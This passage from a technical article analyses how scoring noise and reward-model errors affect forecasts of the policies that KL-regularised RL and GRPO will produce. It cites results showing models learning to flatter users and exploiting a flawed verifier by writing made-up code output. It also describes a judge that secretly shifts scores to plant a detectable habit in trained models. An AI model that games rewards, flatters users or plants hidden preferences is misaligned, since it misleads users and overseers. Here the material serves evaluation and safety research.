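Repeating RL with a different random seed gave a median error of 0.12 for GRPO and 0.17 for DPO, so PoEM did slightly worse than a second run on these rewards. For DPO, the predicted policies earned about the right reward, but on most targets they were further from the trained policy than the untrained model was, so matching the reward is not enough to show that a prediction has the right behaviour. On mathematics problems, where the target rewards combined correctness and brevity, PoEM came within 1.3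 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single expert was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

Rewards that were not combinations of the old ones were harder to predict. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore calculate coverage, the share of the variation in the new scores that the experts' log-ratios explain, before generating any text. On the GRPO experts, PoEM recovered a median of 55% of the reward gain when coverage was high and 22% when it was low. Raising γ helped much less when coverage was low, because changing the temperature cannot add a behaviour that none of the experts learned.

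These accuracy figures do not transfer directly to predictions made from scored candidates alone. PoEM starts from policies that have already been trained, so their log-ratios reflect early stopping, limited capacity and the particular algorithm. Tilting a candidate pool uses none of this information and depends entirely on the scores and the chosen temperature. Hamidieh and colleagues also did not test whether PoEM can predict rare failures. They note that the prediction could fail, even when coverage looks good, if a response that exploits the reward never appears in the calibration samples.

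## Which scoring errors matter for the prediction, and how to measure them

The calculations so far assumed that each candidate's score equals the reward it would get in training. Real scores contain errors, and people use "reward noise" for several kinds that affect a forecast differently. A reward model can consistently overrate flattery. A language-model judge can give the same answer different grades when it scores it twice. An evaluator can score the candidates with a cheaper judge than the one that will supply the training reward.

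### Fixed errors in the training reward

A scoring error that the reward model makes consistently can worsen the learned behaviour without making the prediction less accurate, as long as the evaluator scores the candidates with the same model. Suppose a frozen reward model always scores flattering answers 0.65, although its designers think they deserve 0.40. RL optimises the 0.65, so the tilting formula should use 0.65 too. At β = 0.1, the policy that is optimal for the actual reward flatters in 12.6% of responses. An evaluator who corrected the score to 0.40 would predict 1.2%.

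A fixed scoring error can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic problems with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and make up the code's output. When it was "Certainly", the model mostly still did the arithmetic but stopped improving early. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the final accuracies as 0.6% for "python" and 64.3% for "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

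An evaluator who scored candidates with the correct verifier would miss both outcomes. Scoring them with the flawed verifier would reveal the problem if some candidates contained the word, but it might still understate the collapse. Right answers and wrongly accepted ones all score 1, so the exact tilted policy keeps their original proportions relative to each other, whereas the trained model almost entirely stopped producing right answers.

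A verifier's error rate can also change during training, even if its score for each response stays the same, because the policy starts to produce different responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The tilting formula uses each response's score rather than an average error rate, so it accounts for this shift if the candidate pool contains the kinds of response that the trained policy will favour.

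### Randomness in the training reward

Many runs use a language-model judge that samples its grade, so the same response can earn 0.6 on one occasion and 0.7 on another. Write the reward as r̄(y) + ε, where r̄(y) is the judge's average score for response y, and ε is a new random error with mean zero each time. The objective is linear in the reward, so the errors average out:

J(π) = E_π[r̄(y) + ε] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[r̄(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

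The optimum is therefore π_ref · exp(r̄/β), renormalised. A judge that scores flattering answers 0.45 half the time and 0.85 the other half leads to the same tilted policy as one that always scores them 0.65.

For pass/fail rewards, random errors do change the average. Suppose a verifier passes a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and fails a right one with probability ρ⁻, regardless of what the answer looks like. If r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

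ρ⁺ + J · r*, with J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Here J is Youden's index, not the objective J(π). The offset ρ⁺ cancels, and multiplying by J raises the effective temperature from β to β/J. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, J is 0.7. At β = 0.5, tilting then raises a 50% success rate to 80%, compared with 88% if scoring were error-free. A forecast that uses the verifier's own average scores already includes this effect, but one that uses exact correctness labels has to multiply them by J.

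#### When the recipe divides by the group's standard deviation

Under GRPO's normalisation, random scoring errors matter even if they leave every average score unchanged, because they enlarge the divisor. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let s(x) be the standard deviation of the average scores across responses to prompt x. For large groups and independent noise, GRPO divides by √(s(x)² + σ²) instead of s(x). In the running example, where s(x) is 0.053, a judge with a realistic σ of 0.06 raises the divisor to 0.080. At β = 1.88, this raises the effective temperature from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowers the predicted share of flattery from 0.126 to 0.096, assuming the divisor stays at its starting value. A forecast of such a run therefore needs averaged scores for the tilt, but the standard deviation of single scores for the divisor.

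*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the pass/fail version, in which random flips multiply the reward part of GRPO's gradient by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. With the same error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, this factor is 0.70 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.45 for one it solves 5% of the time. Without division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, it is 0.70 for both. The division also makes individual updates less reliable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in a prompt's gradient estimate is at least proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance.

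### Slower learning or a worse end point

If noise only weakens the signal, longer training might make up for it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, a study from January 2026, examine this for GRPO with random pass/fail errors. They sort a model's responses into right and wrong and derive an equation for p, the probability of a wrong response. In its simplest form it is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ_r) · p²(1 − p)²

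where η is the learning rate and σ_r is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however small J is, so noise changes the speed of learning but not the outcome. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, nothing pushes the policy in either direction, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with no KL penalty. They flipped the verifier's results at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

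| J | False-positive rate ρ⁺ | False-negative rate ρ⁻ | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The results support the predicted change of direction at J = 0. They do not show that noisy runs eventually catch up, because training stopped after two passes through the data, and Rad and colleagues do not settle what the final accuracy would be. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the reward may explain part of this. At the starting accuracy, that standard deviation is about 0.44 with the false positives and 0.19 with the false negatives, so the false positives weaken the signal more.

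Rad and colleagues show that adding a KL penalty makes training settle at a balance between reward and penalty, and that this balance depends on J. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under a fixed penalty, noise strictly lowers the final success rate. The tilting formula is consistent with both results. As β approaches 0, the tilted policy's probability of giving a right answer approaches 1 for any positive J, but at any fixed β above zero, a smaller J raises the effective temperature and lowers that probability.

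The loss varies widely in practice. When El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model reached 74.3% with clean rewards, 69.4% with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and 48.4% with rates of 0.4 and 0.5. On harder problems, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points at rates of 0.3 and 0.4. These runs had a fixed length, so slow learning may account for some of the losses. Gupta and Joshi add that the runs lacked the usual limit on update size, and that restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

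Their survey reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In theory the score should not change, because a random reward has the same average for every response, so the tilted policy is the reference policy. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether Qwen's gains come from the limit on update size, from test problems in its earlier training data, or from the strength of the model.

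### Noise in the evaluator's own scores

Even if the evaluator's errors average to zero, they raise a candidate's expected weight, because the tilting formula takes the exponential of each score. Suppose a candidate's true average reward is r, but a single judge call returns r + ε. At β = 0.05, an error of +0.06 multiplies the candidate's weight by 3.32, and an error of −0.06 multiplies it by 0.30. If the two errors are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1.81 rather than 1.

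For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average multiplier has an exact formula. It is the integral of exp(ε/β) times the Gaussian density, and the combined exponent can be rearranged as

ε/β − ε²/(2σ²) = σ²/(2β²) − (ε − σ²/β)²/(2σ²)

The last term is the exponent of another Gaussian density, which integrates to one. This leaves

E[exp((r + ε)/β)] = exp(r/β) · exp(σ²/(2β²))

Averaging k independent scores before taking the exponential reduces the noise variance from σ² to σ²/k. The table gives the expected inflation of a candidate's weight for σ = 0.06.

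| β | One score | Mean of 5 scores | Mean of 20 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 2.05 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 0.02 | 90 | 2.46 | 1.25 |

Keeping the inflation under 10% requires averaging two scores per candidate at β = 0.1, eight at β = 0.05 and 48 at β = 0.02. The averaging has to come before the exponentiation, because exponentiating each score first and then averaging the k weights leaves the expected inflation unchanged.

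If every candidate has the same σ, the expected inflation is the same for all, and normalisation removes it in a very large pool. In an ordinary pool, a few candidates whose scores are too high by chance can receive much of the total weight. If the judge grades some strategies less consistently than others, the inflation differs between them and does not cancel.

The Gaussian formula is an approximation, since judges usually give whole-number grades within a fixed range. It works well while σ is smaller than β, but it can overstate the inflation when the penalty is weak. If the errors are exactly +0.06 or −0.06, the inflation at β = 0.02 is 10, while the formula gives 90.

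A sampled judge can therefore make a forecast less accurate even if it does no harm in training. Training can use one grade per response because its optimum depends only on the average grade, but the evaluator needs several grades per response to estimate that average.

Averaging repeated calls to a substitute scorer does not reduce its consistent disagreements with the training reward. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of twelve models that graded essays, concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Averaging different judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. If the same holds for numerical scores, averaging nine judges would roughly halve the variance of their errors instead of dividing it by nine.

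### Estimating σ

The simplest method is to score the same output several times with the same settings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) does this with two small judges, which score each response three times from 0 to 100. To estimate σ², the evaluator computes the variance of each candidate's k scores, dividing by k − 1, and averages these variances across candidates. A few repeats are enough if there are many candidates. With roughly Gaussian noise, three scores for each of 100 candidates give σ with a standard error of about 5%.

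The same data separate noise from real differences between candidates. If the true scores for one prompt have variance τ², the candidates' mean scores have variance

τ² + σ²/k

so subtracting σ²/k from the observed variance of the means gives τ². In the running example with σ = 0.06 and five scores per candidate, the means would have a standard deviation of about 0.0595. Squaring this and subtracting 0.06²/5 gives a τ of 0.053, which is correct. Single scores would have a standard deviation of 0.080, and 56% of their variance would be noise.

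Many studies report the intraclass correlation (ICC), τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of the variance in single scores that comes from real differences between outputs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a similar measure and treats values above 0.7 as acceptable. For tilting, σ itself is more useful, because the inflation depends on σ/β. The ICC also depends on which outputs are scored. If they answer different prompts, τ² includes differences between prompts, so the ICC can be high even when the judge can't distinguish candidates for the same prompt.

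An ordinary reward model gives identical text the same score every time, so scoring it repeatedly reveals no noise. Rewording an output without changing its meaning shows how much the score depends on phrasing. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase prompts and responses. A conventionally trained reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two responses then fell by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat and 11.8 on safety questions. Wu and colleagues also found large changes in the raw scores. This sensitivity to phrasing is scoring noise if a different scorer will supply the training reward. If the same reward model will train the policy, the sensitivity is a fixed error that the policy can exploit, so the evaluator should leave it in the scores.

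Developers sometimes retrain the reward model between the forecast and the run. Training several copies with different random seeds shows how much the scores could change. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and measured the variance of their scores and of the score margin between the accepted and rejected responses. The margin is the better measure for tilting because an offset added to both scores cancels. The ten models share a network and differ only in their small output layers, so fully retrained models would probably differ more.

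If these sources of noise are independent, their variances add. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the variation between calls.

### Published magnitudes

Yagubyan (2026) estimates σ directly in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two good responses to each of 29 tasks on a scale of 1 to 10, with 50 repeats at temperature 1. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, or roughly 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. This noise made up 44.7% of the total variance. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, but these figures include differences between tasks. The average gap between two responses to the same task was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, smaller than the noise in a single score. Yagubyan chose closely matched responses, most of which scored above 9, so σ could differ for weaker answers.

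Other studies confirm that averaging helps. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades for space mission plans had an ICC of 0.748 for one score and 0.937 for the mean of five. Independent noise would produce this improvement: 5 × 0.748/(1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of the twelve essay graders reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed two.

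Some judges are much less consistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. Even the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the size of the gap between neighbouring models in the benchmark's ranking. These intervals are for averages over many items, so σ for a single output is larger.

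Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes much but not all of the variation. In Yagubyan's pairwise tests, the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the essay graders, a sampling temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats. A temperature of 0 can also introduce a bias if the training judge samples its grades. A judge that gives an answer 9 points 60% of the time and 10 points otherwise averages 9.4, but at temperature 0 it would normally return 9.

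Changing the judge or its instructions can affect the verdict more than repeating the same call. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same response on 76% of tasks. Rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

Published error rates for reward models measure disagreement with the truth, not variation between repeated scores. El Mansouri and colleagues converted three models' scores to pass or fail and compared them with the true correctness of the answers. One mathematics model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of right ones, another had rates of 2.0% and 39.2%, and a model grading code had rates of 53% and 23.3%. If one of these models supplies the training reward, the forecast should include its errors. They count as scoring noise only if the evaluator uses the model in place of an exact checker.

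## How a small error between two close candidates changes their odds

Yagubyan's two judges scored the same answer with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. An error of that size hardly changes a forecast at β = 1 but can reverse one at β = 0.02. The effect is easiest to see with two candidates, because comparing them does not require the normaliser Z.

### From a score error to a probability error

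The tilting formula divides the margin by β, so overestimating the margin by e raises the predicted log-odds by e/β and multiplies the predicted odds by exp(e/β). This factor does not depend on the true margin or the reference probabilities.

Suppose two candidates are equally likely under the reference policy and deserve the same reward. If we count only these two, the correct predicted probability is 0.50 for each. If the evaluator scores the first 0.1 higher than the second, the predictions are as follows:

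| β | Factor on the odds | Predicted probability of the first candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.525 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.731 |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 0.881 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 0.99995 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, apply the same formula to real differences in reward. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better of two equally likely outputs about 10^43 times as likely as the other. They argue that models often give less varied answers after RL because the optimum of the objective itself often puts almost all the probability on one kind of output, so even a perfectly executed run would lose variety. In a small simulation, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring action when the penalty was weak. With a strong penalty, it covered more of the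 good actions but left more probability on bad ones. A scoring error of 0.1 has the same effect in the formula as a real gap of 0.1, so a forecast can show the same concentration when the true rewards are tied.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims instead that a KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse. It proves that the optimal policy gives every action a non-zero probability as long as the reference policy does. The proof is correct, but an output with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more realistic. It attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, and says that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

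Scoring errors change the odds less if the penalty measures KL(π_ref‖π), as GRPO's penalty effectively does. For that penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. With raw rewards, a false gap of 0.1 then moves the first candidate from 0.50 to 0.707 at β = 0.1, to 0.809 at β = 0.05 and to 0.952 at β = 0.01. As β falls, the other candidate's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially.

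### Where the prediction is most sensitive

Let Δ be the margin of the first candidate over the second, and let L be the logarithm of their reference odds. The predicted probability of the first is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−L − Δ/β))

The derivative of 1/(1 + e^(−u)) with respect to u is p(1 − p), and here u rises by 1/β for each unit of margin. Therefore

dp/dΔ = p(1 − p)/β

The product p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2, so a small error e moves a prediction near even odds by about e/(4β). At β = 0.02, an error of 0.01 moves a 50% prediction by about 12 percentage points but a 99% prediction by only about half a point.

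The prediction is most sensitive to a small reward error when the predicted odds are even, which happens at Δ = −βL. If the two candidates have equal reference probabilities, L is zero and the odds are even when the rewards are tied. Otherwise, the rarer candidate needs a higher reward to reach even odds. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference policy produces the lower-scoring output about 6.7 times as often. The formula gives even odds at β ≈ 0.132, and in their simulation the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β ≈ 0.132, the prediction is more than twice as sensitive to error with this reward gap of 0.25 as it would be if the rewards were tied.

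A small scoring error can change the prediction less under a very weak penalty than under a moderate one. Suppose two candidates have equal reference probabilities and a true margin of 0.05. To first order, an error of 0.01 in the margin moves the predicted probabilities by 0.25 percentage points at β = 1, 3.9 points at β = 0.05, and 0.7 points at β = 0.01, where the better candidate is already above 99%. The sensitivity peaks when β is about 0.65 times the margin. At β = 0.01, however, an error large enough to reverse the margin can move nearly all the probability to the worse candidate.

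In the running example, flattery (strategy C) has a true reward of 0.65. The table gives its predicted share when the evaluator scores it 0.05 too low or too high but scores the other two strategies correctly.

| β | C scored 0.60 | C scored 0.65 (correct) | C scored 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.126 | 0.192 |
| 0.05 | 0.104 | 0.240 | 0.461 |
| 0.02 | 0.124 | 0.632 | 0.954 |
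| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.955 | 1.000 |

At β = 1, the error has a negligible effect. At β = 0.02, scoring flattery (strategy C) 0.05 too low cuts its predicted share from 63% to 12%, so an evaluator might approve a reward that would make the model flatter users most of the time. The low score ties C with the long, formatted answer (strategy B). Outputs with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at any β, and C starts out a seventh as common as B, so C's predicted share can't exceed one eighth while the two are tied.

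GX-Chen and colleagues also changed small margins on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run settled on a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. They then gave the rarer number a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was, which makes the optimal odds even. Many of these runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often. The bonus for an output a seventh as common as the other is only 0.039 at β = 0.02, which is less than the noise in one of Yagubyan's scores.

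### Wrong and confidently wrong

Noise can lead the evaluator to prefer the wrong candidate. Suppose each score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The variances of the two scores add, so the measured margin has mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2. If the true margin Δ is positive, the measured one has the wrong sign with probability

Φ(−Δ/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, this is 36%. The penalty has no influence on it, because dividing a margin by β cannot change its sign. What β does change is how confident the wrong forecast looks. The table assumes equal reference probabilities.

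| β | Correct probability of the better candidate | Chance that the worse candidate scores higher | Chance that the forecast gives the worse candidate over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.622 | 36% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.731 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.02 | 0.924 | 36% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 36% | 31% |

At β = 1, getting the sign of the margin wrong does little harm because the forecast stays close to even. At β = 0.01, most wrong forecasts are also extreme, so a predicted probability near 1 is weak evidence that the evaluator ranked the candidates correctly. For a measured margin of 0.05 with this much noise, the formula gives the first candidate a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.01. But if all true margins were equally plausible before the measurement, the chance that the first candidate's true reward is higher is only 64%.

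When the reference probabilities are unequal, the evaluator usually wants to know which candidate will be more common, and the answer depends on β. The distance to even odds is then |Δ + βL| instead of Δ. Suppose the evaluator scores one flattering answer and one formatted answer with σ = 0.06 and uses each score for its whole strategy. The chance of naming the wrong strategy as the more common one is 4% at β = 0.1, because the noise is rarely large enough to offset B's higher reference probability. It rises to 45% at β = 0.02, close to the crossover, and then falls towards 28% as β approaches zero.

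### A worst-case bound

An evaluator who knows only that no score is off by more than ε can still bound the error in any predicted probability, whether for one output or a whole strategy.

Let A be any set of outputs. The evaluator's errors multiply each output's weight by a factor between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β). The predicted odds of A rise most if the evaluator overrates every output in A by ε and underrates every other output by ε, which multiplies the odds under the correct tilted policy by exp(2ε/β). The errors can therefore move the log-odds by at most 2ε/β in either direction.

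A shift of fixed size in the log-odds changes the probability most where the logistic curve is steepest, so the worst case runs from −ε/β to +ε/β, centred on even odds. The change in probability is then

1/(1 + e^(−ε/β)) − 1/(1 + e^(ε/β)) = tanh(ε/(2β))

No event's predicted probability can be wrong by more than tanh(ε/(2β)). Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove that two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most tanh(H/4), where H is the logarithm of the largest ratio of their probabilities for a single outcome divided by the smallest such ratio. Here H is at most 2ε/β, which gives the bound above. They also show that some distributions reach the general bound, so it cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

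| ε/β | Largest possible error in a probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

The bound is useful while ε is well below β. To guarantee every probability to within 10 percentage points, scores must be accurate to about a fifth of β, which is 0.02 at β = 0.1 and 0.004 at β = 0.02. Suppose the training reward is continuous but the evaluator's judge gives whole-number grades out of 10. Rounding alone can cause errors of up to 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, which makes the bound 85 percentage points at β = 0.02. Grades out of 100 reduce the rounding error to 0.005 and the bound to 12 percentage points.

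An error shared by all candidates cancels, so ε only needs to be half the difference between the largest and smallest errors. If a judge overrates every answer by 0.28 to 0.32, ε is 0.02. The bound does not apply to Gaussian noise, which has no maximum.

For a particular behaviour, the range of odds is more informative than the tanh bound. If a behaviour has a predicted probability of 0.1%, with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, its correct odds are within a factor of e of the predicted odds, so its correct probability is between 0.04% and 0.27%. The tanh bound would allow an error of 24 percentage points.

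#### When only a few scores are wrong

Sometimes the scores are accurate except on one unusual kind of response. *SAGE* (2026) proves a bound for a related case, where only a small share p of the reference policy's outputs earns any reward, up to a maximum of R_max. Tilting then changes the probability of any event by at most (exp(R_max/β) − 1) · p. The same algebra applies to scoring errors, with the correct tilted policy in place of the reference policy and the error in place of the reward. If the evaluator overrates 1% of the correct policy's outputs by up to 0.05, the predicted probability of any event is off by at most 0.6 percentage points at β = 0.1 and 11 at β = 0.02. At β = 0.01 the bound exceeds 1, and the exact worst case is 59 percentage points.

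Underrating is less dangerous than overrating here. If the affected outputs make up 1% of the correct policy, removing them entirely changes any probability by at most one percentage point. But a response that is rare in the reference policy may be common in the correct tilted policy, as flattery is at β = 0.02, and underrating it can then make the prediction miss most of the behaviour.

The average accuracy of the scores can therefore be misleading. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* uses an error measure that depends on the strength of the penalty. With a very strong penalty, the measure equals the mean squared error over reference outputs. As the penalty weakens, it rises towards the square of the largest error.

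With no penalty, a tiny error can make a forecast jump. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that if several actions tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make one of them the only optimal choice. A policy that split its probability equally between two tied actions would then move half of it onto one of them. Any positive β removes this discontinuity, because tanh(ε/(2β)) is at most ε/(2β) and so shrinks to zero with the error. This helps little in practice when β is tiny. At β = 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the margin between two truly tied candidates raises the predicted probability of one from 0.5 to 0.99995.

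### Small deliberate errors in a real training run

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes how a company that sells a judge's scores can alter them slightly to recognise models that others train on them. The judge secretly adds 5 points out of 100 to a sufficiently good response with a chosen habit, such as using double quotes in code, and subtracts 5 from one with the opposite habit. A model trained on these scores picks up the habit, which the company can detect from the model's answers.

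Li and colleagues argue that the hidden preference leaves clear differences in quality intact. It adjusts each response's score by at most 5 points, so it can change the gap between two responses by at most 10, and responses more than 10 points apart keep their order. Similarly, if each of a forecaster's scores is off by at most ε, any measured margin above 2ε has the right sign. This holds at every β, whereas the tanh bound, which limits the error in the probabilities, becomes useless when the penalty is weak.

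Li and colleagues also derive a pairwise formula, in which the log-odds between two candidates shift by the difference between their adjustments divided by β. Their runs used β = 0.04, so a 10-point difference on the raw scale would shift the log-odds by 250. They warn against this reading because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, and they treat the formula as qualitative. If the scores in a group had a standard deviation of 10 points, the effective temperature would be 0.4 and the shift would be 25. The formula would still predict that the favoured habit takes over completely.

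The measured effects were much smaller. The experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GPT-6 Astra as the judge and four hidden preferences about how to solve problems. Among correct answers that clearly showed one habit or its opposite, the usual 5-point adjustment made the favoured habits 15.4 percentage points more common than in a model trained without adjustments. Adjustments of 1, 2.5 and 10 points gave increases of 4.2, 11.5 and 17.2 percentage points. With a single preference and a 5-point adjustment, the increase ranged from 6.0 percentage points for a small Qwen model to 64.9 for Llama-3-8B, and it also depended on the task.

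So a consistent error of a few per cent of the scale can noticeably change a trained model's behaviour, but the exact optimum poorly predicted the size of the change. The runs made only one pass through their data, with at most 250 updates, and had probably not reached the optimum.

### How many repeat scores a pair needs

Averaging k independent scores for each candidate reduces the standard deviation of the margin's error from σ√2 to σ√(2/k). The error in the predicted log-odds then has a standard deviation of

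σ√(2/k)/β

To reduce the standard deviation of the log-odds error to a target t, the evaluator needs k = 2σ²/(t²β²) scores per candidate. With σ = 0.2 and β = 0.05, a target of 0.5 requires 128 scores per candidate. This target is fairly loose, since an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.65 and moves an even forecast to 62%. The table gives the number of scores per candidate for t = 0.5, rounded up.

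| β | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 32 | 128 |
| 0.02 | 72 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 288 | 800 | 3,200 |

Halving β quadruples the number of scores needed. If the run rescales its rewards, β in this formula is the effective temperature in the units of the evaluator's scores. Scoring both candidates in the same call may help, because strictness or leniency that applies to both cancels in the margin. If the errors in the two candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.5, half as many scores are enough.

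Getting the order of two candidates right often takes fewer scores than getting their odds right. For a true margin of 0.05 and σ = 0.1, 22 scores per candidate reduce the chance of a wrong sign to 5%, whatever β is. Estimating the odds to the precision used in the table takes 200 scores per candidate at β = 0.02. That precision matters only if the predicted odds are fairly close to even. With a true margin of 0.1, σ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the correct log-odds for equally likely candidates are 10, and 50 scores per candidate leave a standard deviation of 2. Even if the estimate is two standard deviations too low, the predicted probability is still above 99.7%, so the 800 scores in the table are unnecessary. An evaluator with a limited budget can score every candidate a few times and use the remaining calls on pairs whose predicted odds could still favor either candidate.

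## How noise and spread change the predicted shares of whole strategies

The running example gave every output within a strategy the same reward. Real scores vary within a strategy, because some outputs are better than others and because the judge makes errors. Tilting takes the exponential of each score, so a strategy's highest-scoring outputs count for more than its average ones. A strategy's predicted share therefore depends on the spread of its scores as well as their mean, and an estimate of that share from a small pool can be badly wrong.

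### The weight of a strategy

To predict the share of a strategy S, add up the tilted probabilities of its outputs:

π*(S) = Σ_{y in S} π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z = π_ref(S) · m_S / Z

Here π_ref(S) is the strategy's reference share, and m_S is the average of exp(r/β) over the outputs the reference policy produces when it uses that strategy. In a candidate pool, the average of exp(r/β) over the strategy's candidates estimates m_S.

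If the scores within a strategy are roughly Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation s, the integral used earlier for scoring noise gives

log m_S = μ/β + s²/(2β²)

Multiplying by β shows that the strategy gets the same weight as one whose outputs all have reward μ + s²/(2β). The bonus for spread, s²/(2β), grows as β falls and the penalty weakens.

Suppose the quality of direct answers in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.12, while the standard deviation is 0.05 for both formatted and flattering answers. The means stay at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65, respectively.

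| β | Shares of A, B and C without spread | Shares of A, B and C with spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574, 0.370, 0.056 | 0.576, 0.369, 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 0.338, 0.536, 0.126 | 0.481, 0.420, 0.099 |
| 0.05 | 0.143, 0.617, 0.240 | 0.644, 0.257, 0.100 |

When the prediction includes the spread of scores within each strategy, direct answers fall from 60% to 48% of responses at β = 0.1, then rise to 64% at β = 0.05. A prediction from the strategies' mean scores alone would be 14% at β = 0.05. The share rises because the policy moves towards the best direct answers, which score higher than almost any flattering one.

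Under the Gaussian formula, tilting moves the average score within a strategy from μ to μ + s²/β. For direct answers at β = 0.02, the new average would be 1.22, which is impossible on a 0-to-1 scale. The formula is unreliable when μ + s²/β comes near the top of the range, so the evaluator should then average exp(r/β) over the candidates directly.

### Mild tilting and rare high scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same decomposition to study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let p be the reference share of agreeing answers, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

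p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)/Z

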